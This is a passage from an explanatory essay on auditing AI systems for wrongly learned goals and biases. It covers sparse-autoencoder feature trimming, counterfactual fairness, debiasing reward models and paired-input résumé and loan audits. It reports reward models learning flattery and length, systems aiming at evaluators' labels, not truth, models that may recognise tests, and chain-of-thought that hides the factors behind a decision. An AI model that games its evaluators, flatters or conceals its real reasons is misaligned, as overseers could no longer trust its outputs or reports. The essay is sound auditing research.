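Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. On any given input, fᵢ(x) is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the error, which is whatever the features do not capture. In this work, the error made up between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. An auditor who looks only at features will not see that part.

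### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues called their method SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, and tested it on short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every biography correctly using either profession or gender. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time, which showed that it had mostly learned gender.

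The balanced set was only for scoring. To correct the classifier, Marks and colleagues used the ambiguous training set and looked for the features that contributed most to its accuracy there. They measured a feature's contribution by its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | fᵢ = 0) − m(x)

where m is a measure of the classifier's error and the first term is its value with the feature switched off. Doing this separately for every feature would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes.

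This gave them 67 influential features. For each one, they read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They judged that 55 of the 67 were related to gender rather than the task. Switching those 55 off raised accuracy at predicting profession to 88.5%. Retraining the final classifier on the same ambiguous data, with those features still off, raised it to 93.1%.

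| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about half the time on the balanced set. The last column shows the accuracy on profession for the classifier's worst group of the four. With retraining, the repaired classifier did about as well overall as one trained on balanced data, but slightly worse on its worst group.

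The comparison with neurons is a strong point in favour of sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose by hand which ones to switch off, so they used the balanced data to choose. The result was still much worse than SHIFT's, even though SHIFT did not have the advantage of using that data.

SHIFT keeps most of the proxy audit's procedure. Features replace the steps of a program, the indirect effect measures influence, and a person judges whether each use is legitimate. But measuring association would not have helped here, because every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. Any feature was therefore exactly as strongly associated with profession as with gender, so the auditors had to recognise what the features meant.

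One objection is that they did so with the help of general text, which includes male nurses and female professors and so may have supplied the information that the problem is supposed to withhold. Marks thinks the training biographies would have been enough, because some features respond only to female pronouns. An auditor who had only the biographies could not strictly rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but that would be a strange hypothesis. Marks accepts that ruling out alternatives could be a more serious problem for larger models and subtler behaviour.

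### Recognising a feature that should not be there

SHIFT did not need gender labels for the biographies, so in one sense it can find an unwanted cue that nobody has named. But Marks and colleagues had planted the cue themselves, and gender is easy to recognise. In a harder test, the auditors would not know the flaw in advance. Researchers can run such a test with AuditBench, a collection of language models with planted flaws.

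Marks expects the method to fail on the pair of classifiers that judge statements. The intended one might rely on a feature for "true" and the other on a feature for "true according to smart humans". An auditor interprets features by looking at the inputs that activate them, and these two would be active on the same statements wherever smart humans are right. To tell the features apart, the auditor would need to identify statements that smart humans get wrong, which makes the task as difficult as telling the classifiers apart by their behaviour.

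This objection seems right to me only where the unwanted concept closely tracks the wanted one.

In the vault example, the unintended classifier has to process information about cameras on every input, while the intended one doesn't need to. Marks considers such cases the most promising for this kind of inspection. The harder case may offer similar warning signs, such as a feature for how smart the questioner is affecting the content of the model's answer. The same feature would be harmless if it affected only the phrasing, so the auditor has to trace what the feature does as well as what activates it.

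Inspection may also have an advantage over behavioural tests when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test has to compute somewhere that it is in one, and an auditor might find a feature for that, depending on how much the sparse autoencoder captures.

Even when an auditor understands a feature perfectly, it may be hard to decide whether the feature is legitimate. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) analysed 65 papers in depth and found four common reasons researchers call a correlation "spurious": it is irrelevant to the task, it does not hold for new data, a human would not use it, or it causes harm. These reasons can conflict. For instance, the height of the tide does not cause moonlight, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so a model could reasonably use one to predict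 the other.

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer intended rather than on the data. In lending, laws and company policies state part of that intention. In the audit of the biographies, one word, "profession", described the task. Someone auditing a general-purpose assistant would need a much fuller account of what its developers want before they could judge thousands of features.

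### Later results on sparse autoencoders and probes

*SAEBench (2025)*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that switching features off achieves:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The three accuracies are those of the classifier with the features turned off, the original biased classifier, and a classifier trained without the bias. By this formula, the original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, before retraining. Scores on the benchmark can be much lower. The best score in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* was 0.53, with 100 features turned off. With 500 off, no score was above 0.34, perhaps because the classifier had also lost features it needed.

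The benchmark does not test whether an auditor can notice the unwanted cue, which is the part of SHIFT that matters most for finding an unknown goal. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations, to choose which features to switch off, and someone has to train that probe on the unwanted cue. A high score therefore shows that the autoencoder has separated gender from profession, but not that an auditor would have noticed gender. This makes the benchmark closer to concept erasure, which removes a concept that someone has already named.

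Researchers still use this test. *Aligned Training (2026)* reports that a new training method for sparse autoencoders consistently improved the score on Pythia-160M. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the standard method was slightly better when few features were active at once, and the new one was better otherwise. Both models are tiny compared with current commercial systems, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* notes that the test uses only two datasets.

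In the most thorough comparison with simpler tools, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 tasks, some on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B and some on sparse autoencoder features. Adding the feature-based probes to a practitioner's options brought no overall improvement, even when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The feature-based probes also often did worse when the inputs changed.

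One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, automatically labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English text, where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor who switched off this feature might believe they had removed the concept when they had removed only its English form.

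Some descriptions were wrong. A feature that identified Italian places with a score of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". SHIFT depends on a person's judgement of what each feature means, so an error like this could lead an auditor to keep a feature they should remove.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an unwanted cue that nobody had pointed out to them. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one useful sparse autoencoder feature responded mainly to punctuation. They checked the texts and found that the AI-written ones were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But they could have found this without a sparse autoencoder, because an ordinary probe also responded most to punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Their tasks were not designed around a cue that matches the label perfectly, so the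 results do not refute SHIFT, but they do mean that anyone who claims success for it should first try a simpler method.

Two other papers identify weaknesses that matter for misgeneralized goals. *Feature Hedging (2025)* argues that correlated features break sparse autoencoders that have too few features. Wanted and unwanted cues are correlated in the training data whenever a goal misgeneralizes, although an autoencoder may be trained on broader text where the cues appear separately. *Stop Probing, Start Coding (2026)* argues that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail at compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of familiar concepts. A male nurse would be a new combination for a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses.

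*UNMASK (2026)* also measures association, but it doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It generates candidate patterns for a text classifier, written as yes-or-no tests, and runs each one on every training example. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern is strongly associated with a label and the association also holds on held-out data. The method must still deal with the legitimacy problem, because some patterns are part of what a label means, such as the word "refund" in a category for refund requests.

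This kind of search detects cues by how they vary with the label, so it cannot find a cue that never varies, such as the coin's position in the original CoinRun levels.

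## Counterfactual fairness and causal models of a system's goal

Associations in a dataset describe only what happened, so an auditor needs causal assumptions to work out what a model would have done if some fact had been different. Counterfactual fairness makes those assumptions explicit, and alignment researchers have adapted it to train models that ignore irrelevant cues. It is harder to apply to goals, because an auditor cannot edit a system's goal the way they can edit an input.

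### The definition and its three steps

A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define this using a causal model. The model contains background variables U, which nobody observes, and observed variables, which include the protected attribute A and the person's other features X. Its equations produce each observed variable from its causes. A predictor Ŷ meets the criterion if, for anyone with features x and attribute a,

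P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides concern the same person. On the left, the attribute keeps its actual value. On the right, the auditor sets it to a′ and recalculates everything it affects, while the person's background variables stay the same.

For example, suppose a law school admits everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, and applicants in group 1 have had worse schooling than those in group 0. The causal model is

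X = 70 − 10A + U

where X is the score, A is the group, and U is everything else that affects the score, such as how hard the applicant studied. An applicant from group 1 scored 65. The auditor takes three steps:

1. Infer the background variable. Since 65 = 70 − 10 + U, U must be 5.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and keep U at 5.
3. Recompute the decision. The score becomes 70 + 5 = 75, which is high enough for admission.

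The school's rule is not counterfactually fair, even though it does not use group directly, because the school refused this applicant but would have admitted her had she belonged to group 0. A rule that admits people when X + 10A is at least 70 is counterfactually fair. X + 10A always equals 70 + U, so it depends only on the background variable, and this applicant scores 75 in either group. More generally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect.

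The fair rule has to use group membership. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively, pricing by colour alone overcharges them. In a simple linear model, adding race as an input corrects this.

Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting their first-year grades. The root-mean-square error was 0.873 with every feature and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The loss of accuracy is fairly small, and some of it is intended, since Kusner and colleagues believe the grades themselves reflect bias.

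### Whether data can confirm the causal model

The verdict on the law school depends on an equation that the data cannot confirm. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The equation above fits these scores if everyone in group 1 loses exactly ten points. But worse schooling might affect people differently, so that the score a person would get in one group only partly predicts their score in the other.

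If the correlation between those two scores is 0.5, the school's records look the same. But the best estimate of the applicant's score in group 0 is 72.5 instead of 75, and there is about a 39% chance that it would have been below 70, in which case the adjusted rule would have refused her. The rule is therefore no longer counterfactually fair. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not show which model is right, because nobody would take the test as a member of both groups.

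This example adapts a counterexample from Silva's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva helped invent counterfactual fairness, and the original paper already conceded that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable". Kusner and colleagues reply that people should treat a causal model as a provisional conjecture, and that a designer can require approximate fairness under several competing models at once. Silva also recommends reporting a range of possible counterfactual results when the data do not determine a single result. Someone prepared to defend their assumptions can therefore use the criterion, but two auditors with the same data can still reach opposite verdicts.

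### Whether race is something one can change

A more philosophical objection is that no one can change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that the social facts a counterfactual would hold fixed are part of what makes someone a member of a racial group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) cites a related conclusion by Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories.

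Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, researchers who randomise the names on job applications change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Silva adds that some aspect of race may still be a cause even if no single intervention could change all of race.

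The reply works well for narrow questions, such as whether an employer reacts to a name. It is less convincing for the law school, where someone must decide what the ten points include. If they include the effect of the applicant's school but not her parents' income, the calculation compares her with a different imaginary person than if they include both. The mathematics does not determine which comparison is fair.

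### Whether the criterion is just demographic parity

Demographic parity is a much simpler criterion, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group:

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

With the bell curves above, the school's original rule admits 50% of group 0 and 16% of group 1, so it fails. The adjusted rule admits 50% of each group. Anyone can check these rates from the school's records, without a causal model.

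Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the background variable. The prediction then depends only on a background variable, so it is counterfactually fair.

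Silva objects that this second step wrongly treats a predictor's output as a cause. The background variable U in a causal model is supposed to be something that helped produce the applicant's score, and labeling a predictor's output U does not give it that role. For example, the adjusted law school rule satisfies demographic parity under both causal models but is counterfactually fair under only one of them.

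Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the equivalence can fail when the causal model is given in advance, but say they consider the case where the modeller may choose one. Silva's objection seems decisive, since the criterion is supposed to describe how the world treats people. An analyst who could pick any model could certify almost any predictor with equal admission rates as counterfactually fair.

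The first direction is more useful. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the well-known case of sex and graduate admissions at Berkeley, assuming no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables. Under that assumption, unequal admission rates show that the decisions were not counterfactually fair. The decisions may still have been reasonable, since women had lower overall admission rates partly because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Some versions of counterfactual fairness therefore count only effects along particular causal paths, which lets an analyst treat the choice of department as legitimate.

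### From protected attributes to irrelevant cues

The same requirement makes sense when the attribute does not belong to a person. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a model f that reads a product review and predicts how many people will find it helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. If Z is the feature that should not matter and X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z, then f is counterfactually invariant to Z when

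f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

If Z is a protected attribute, this is counterfactual fairness.

Nobody can observe the same review written in a different mood, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of invariance that researchers can check in ordinary data. The direction of causation determines which consequence applies. If the text causes the outcome, as when a review earns helpful votes, and a hidden common cause links Z to the outcome, predictions must be independent of Z (demographic parity). If the outcome causes the text, as when a film's rating shapes what the reviewer writes, predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same outcome (equalized odds). A model can meet either condition without being invariant, and training for the wrong one may not help or may discard useful information.

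Veitch and colleagues prove that if only the misleading association between Z and the outcome changes, and some further conditions hold, the invariant predictor that was most accurate in training is also the most accurate invariant predictor in the new setting. This is close to the guarantee developers want against goal misgeneralization, but they have to name and measure Z, and their data must include more than one value of it, which the original CoinRun levels did not.

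### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

The main alignment use of counterfactual invariance is in reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, usually with the formula

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

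where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ converts their difference into a probability. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer or more flattering, the reward model may learn to score length or flattery. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, identify this with what reinforcement learning researchers call goal misgeneralization.

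*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns the conditions of Veitch and colleagues into a penalty. Developers name a cue and group answers by it, for instance by ranges of length. The penalty grows as the reward model treats the groups more differently. An unconditional version compares all answers across groups, and a conditional version makes the comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers.

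In one test, Wang and colleagues put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of questions. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 19.78%.

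Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to protected attributes, using 60 demographic groupings. The unconditional penalty lowered a score for discrimination by gender, race and age from 0.121 to 0.058, so here the same method served as both a fairness tool and an alignment tool. On film reviews that mentioned music, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the unconditional one raised it to 88.4%. They leave the trade-off between the two versions for future work.

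Another approach is to add edited examples to the training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained reward models to keep preferring the other answer. The models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with most of the gain coming from vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already chose flattering answers less often than people did. Invariance would require a model to ignore a feature, but this kind of training teaches it to penalize the feature.

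Both methods need a list of unwanted cues. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model which qualities should matter, such as factual accuracy, and have it rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally, since neither is relevant any more. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference comparisons, rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. The model also did best on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting that preserved meaning. This method doesn't require knowing the unwanted cues, but it relies on the language model to recognise the good qualities.

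Yang and colleagues try to do without either list. Their method divides the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Additional training removes information about people's preferences from the non-causal part. To test the method, they added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. This lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue by 11.4 percentage points, and theirs by 1.7. Language models trained with the new reward model answered 89.6% of mathematics problems correctly on unfamiliar test sets, compared with 83.1% for those trained with the ordinary one.

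However, the method does not identify causes as such. Its "causal" part keeps whatever predicts people's preferences, which can include a misleading cue. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, it appeared only in the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. Those 4% provided evidence against the phrase, much as a few altered levels did in CoinRun. If the phrase had appeared in every preferred answer and no rejected one, nothing in the data would have led Yang and colleagues' method to exclude it. As *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes, limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

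In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add the assumption that people want answers that reflect the question. They train a decoder to reconstruct the question from the answer and use its error as an extra training signal. The decoder favoured an original answer over a version with stylistic padding 87.7% of the time, and the signal raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a refusal to help with a dangerous request can look off-topic by this measure, so they switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the human preference.

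A language model can learn the wrong goal even when it is trained with a better reward model. If flattering answers are also the most accurate ones throughout training, a reward model that ignores flattery will give the maximum reward both to a system that tries to be accurate and to one that tries to flatter.

### Had the goal been different

An auditor can, at least in principle, change an applicant's race in the input and run the same model again. But finding out what a system would have done with a different goal requires retraining it or altering its internals, because the goal is a property of the system rather than of the input.

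Besides the weather reporter, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Here too, the system could aim either to give the true label or to predict the label its evaluator would give. The evaluator is a human engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would miss some subtle faults in other code.

| Code | Where it appears | Answer under the true-label goal | Answer under the engineer's-label goal |
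|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Training | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious fault | Training | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a subtle fault | Only after training | Incorrect | Correct |

Suppose an auditor takes working code from the training set. Whichever goal the system has, its answer stays the same if the auditor renames the variables or alters another irrelevant detail, and changes if the auditor inserts an obvious fault. The system can therefore pass any number of such tests with either goal.

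When the system's goal replaces the protected attribute in Kusner and colleagues' formula, the formula holds on every training case, because the system would have given the same answer had its goal been the other one. For a lender, that equality would be good news because it would mean that race made no difference, but here it means that the auditor cannot tell from the training cases which goal the system has. The auditor needs a distinguishing input, where the equality fails, such as code with a subtle fault.

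### What causal influence diagrams add

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also includes an agent's decisions and goals. Chance nodes describe the environment, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. In the code example, the code's correctness is a chance node, the system's label is a decision node, and the utility node depends on that label and the engineer's feedback.

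In the diagram, changing the situation means intervening on a chance variable, while changing the goal means replacing the utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses this distinction to define when training leaves a goal undetermined. An environment is ambiguous between two utilities if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. The ambiguity is dangerous if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the unintended utility does very badly on the intended one.

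A diagram also helps a tester decide what to vary. In training, the engineer can effectively see whether the code is correct, so the diagram has an arrow from true correctness to the feedback. When faults are subtle, that arrow disappears because the engineer has to guess, so the tester should look among subtle faults for code the engineer would misjudge. The tester can be sure of the right answers by planting the faults.

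Such a test avoids the hardest problem with counterfactual fairness, which is that nobody can observe the law school applicant as a member of the other group. A tester can run the same system on both the original code and the faulty version and compare the labels. Finding the goals to compare is difficult, however, because a diagram contains only the utilities that someone thought to write down.

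## Tests that change one detail of the input

Economists ran paired-input tests on employers, changing one detail of a job application, long before anyone ran them on language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks.

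Bertrand and Mullainathan compared average callback rates over many résumés because an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names might have noticed. A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier queries, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names and see whether that particular decision changes.

### Why the test needs no causal graph

Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model to work out how the law school applicant's file would have looked if she had belonged to the other group. A paired-input test doesn't need one, because it measures only how the decision changes when one detail of the file changes. The auditor makes that change, so nothing in the applicant's background can explain a difference between the two results. Anyone who can query the decision-making model can test this effect directly.

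The paired-input test is therefore narrower than counterfactual fairness. If an auditor changed the group on the law school applicant's form but left her score at 65, the school would refuse her both times, because its rule doesn't use group. The school would pass the paired-input test even though it fails counterfactual fairness.

The auditor also has to work out what the edited detail conveys. A name can suggest someone's age or social class as well as their race, so a difference in callbacks shows that the name mattered but not exactly why.

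In alignment, the edited detail can be any cue the system should ignore, such as the opinion of the person asking a question. Most research that uses these tests on language models still focuses on hiring and lending, where it is clear which details should not matter.

### Gaps that appeared only with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a résumé audit on language models. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, added names and pronouns that signalled the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. Earlier researchers had found that such instructions removed bias, and Karvonen and Marks found the same with simple prompts.

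They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, even though the instructions against discrimination remained. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no and the employer was Meta.

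Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. The gaps also appeared with material from General Motors and Palantir, and their cause remains unclear.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing names from the résumés did not solve the problem, because the open models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

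An auditor who used only the simple prompts would have cleared all these models. A paired-input test changes one detail and holds the rest of the input fixed, so its result may depend on what the rest of the input contains. Karvonen and Marks's prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so the gaps in real use could differ from those they measured. Newer models may also behave differently.

The models' chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote out before answering, did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a second reading by GPT-4o, and found none. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographics. In one case, the model gave two explanations that would each seem reasonable to someone who had not read the other. The candidate had about twenty years of mostly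 military experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model granted an interview because it judged the skills transferable and more important than some formatting problems in the résumé. When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected the candidate, partly because of the formatting and the military background.

### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender themselves. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, hand that choice to a language model. Their method looks for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought. It has four main steps:

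1. **Propose factors.** A program sorts the inputs for a task into ten groups by similarity. A language model reads three inputs from each group and lists factors that might sway a decision. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
2. **Edit the inputs.** A second language model writes two versions of each input, one with the factor present or stronger and one with it absent or weaker. A third checks the edits, and the researchers discard factors whose edits also changed something else. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
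3. **Compare decisions.** The model under test decides on both versions. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, then shows whether the decisions flip in one direction more often than chance would explain.
4. **Drop the factors that the model cites.** Another language model reads the chain of thought. A factor is out if the reasoning gives it as a justification in more than 30% of responses, either to the original inputs or to the pairs whose decisions flipped.

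The process starts with 200 inputs per factor and adds more in stages. It stops early for factors with very strong evidence and for those with almost no chance of reaching significance.

Suppose the factor is a formal tone in a loan application, and the auditor has 1,500 pairs. These invented results show how the test works:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal version approved** | 700 | 90 |
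| **Formal version refused** | 45 | 665 |

The model approves 790 formal applications and 745 casual ones, a difference of 3 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 1,365 pairs that received the same decision twice. If tone made no difference, the other 135 should split about evenly. With b = 90 flips in favour of the formal version and c = 45 against it, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 45² / 135 = 15

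A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests. But the auditor is testing many factors, and some will look significant by chance. If 80 factors have reached this stage, the auditor divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 80, which gives about 0.0006, and the result is still significant. The auditor then checks the reasoning for the 135 flipped pairs. Tone counts as an unmentioned bias if the reasoning mentions it in 20 of them (15%), but not if the reasoning mentions it in 60 (44%).

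Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Treating the formal and casual applications as two unrelated samples gives an estimated difference of 3 points, give or take 3.6, which does not rule out zero. Using the pairs reduces the margin to 1.5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues detected 52 biases, but only 35 have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The sensitivity gained from pairing helps explain this discrepancy, because they calculated the intervals with a formula for unpaired samples.

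### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The models made decisions on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The 52 detected biases changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4.

They describe these effects as smaller than the 50% gap in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. But that 50% is a relative difference, so a rise in the callback rate from 6% to 9% would be a 50% gap even though it is only three percentage points.

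Again, the gender biases all favoured women and the racial ones all favoured minorities. The search also found factors that earlier, similar audits had not covered. QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require Spanish. Both Gemma models preferred loan applications with a formal tone, and three models preferred those in fluent English.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed one of the largest effects, approving loans 6 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the figure exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. The model's reasoning cited ethnicity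 in only 1.7% of the decisions that flipped when ethnicity changed.

Many stronger influences did appear in the reasoning. In one hiring test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited location every time. A model's list of unmentioned biases can also be short because its reasoning openly mentions demographics. Grok 4.1 Fast's list was empty for university admissions, where 87% of the candidate factors were excluded before the paired tests began because its ordinary reasoning already cited them. Its decisions could still depend on those factors.

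To check that their method works, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases that Gemma was told to hide and correctly dropped all 40 that it was told to state. In the six misses, the model used to check Gemma's reasoning incorrectly marked the factor as cited.

This improves on tests that need a person to name the attribute, but a model still has to propose it after reading 30 inputs. If those inputs were pre-pandemic requests to the restaurant-booking assistant, the model would probably not list the absence of a pandemic among the things that might matter.

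Even when a guess that a factor affects a model's decisions is correct, it can be unclear what the factor represents. To find out whether models favoured Spanish in particular or languages in general, Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the hiring test with French, German and Mandarin on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests an association with ethnicity or culture, though each comparison used only 200 pairs and the uncertainty was large. The CoinRun agent's behaviour on ordinary levels was similarly ambiguous.

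### Comparison with a paraphrase

A language model's answer may change simply because the wording of the input did. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 919 medical questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, while rewording one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the effect of the gender swap is not clear evidence of bias. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap had a larger effect than rewording, changing 7.4% of answers compared with 6.0%.

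Yang and colleagues propose that auditors always compare an edit with a paraphrase of about the same size. They measure what share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) the edit changes, then have a language model reword the original until it has changed a similar share without altering the meaning. Size matters because larger rewordings change more answers. For one medical question, changing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and changing 60% of the tokens changed 14%.

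For each case i, they then calculate

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

Here pᵢ is the original prompt, pᵢ′ the edited version and pᵢ″ the paraphrase. The function d measures how much the model's probabilities for its possible answers differ between two prompts. If the average of Δᵢ is reliably above zero, the edit changes these probabilities more than paraphrasing does. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than counting changed answers, because it detects shifts that leave the answer the same, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of "yes".

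MedPerturb had concluded that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. Yang and colleagues revisited that experiment using the paraphrase baseline. They made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions, asked three questions about each, and applied five measures to two Llama models, which gave 120 tests. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did, and none of those involved changing or removing gender. All five came from adding colourful language, such as exclamations, to the descriptions given to the smaller model.

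Running the same prompt several times would not have adequately replaced the paraphrase baseline. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than the model's ordinary random variation, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than the paraphrase baseline.

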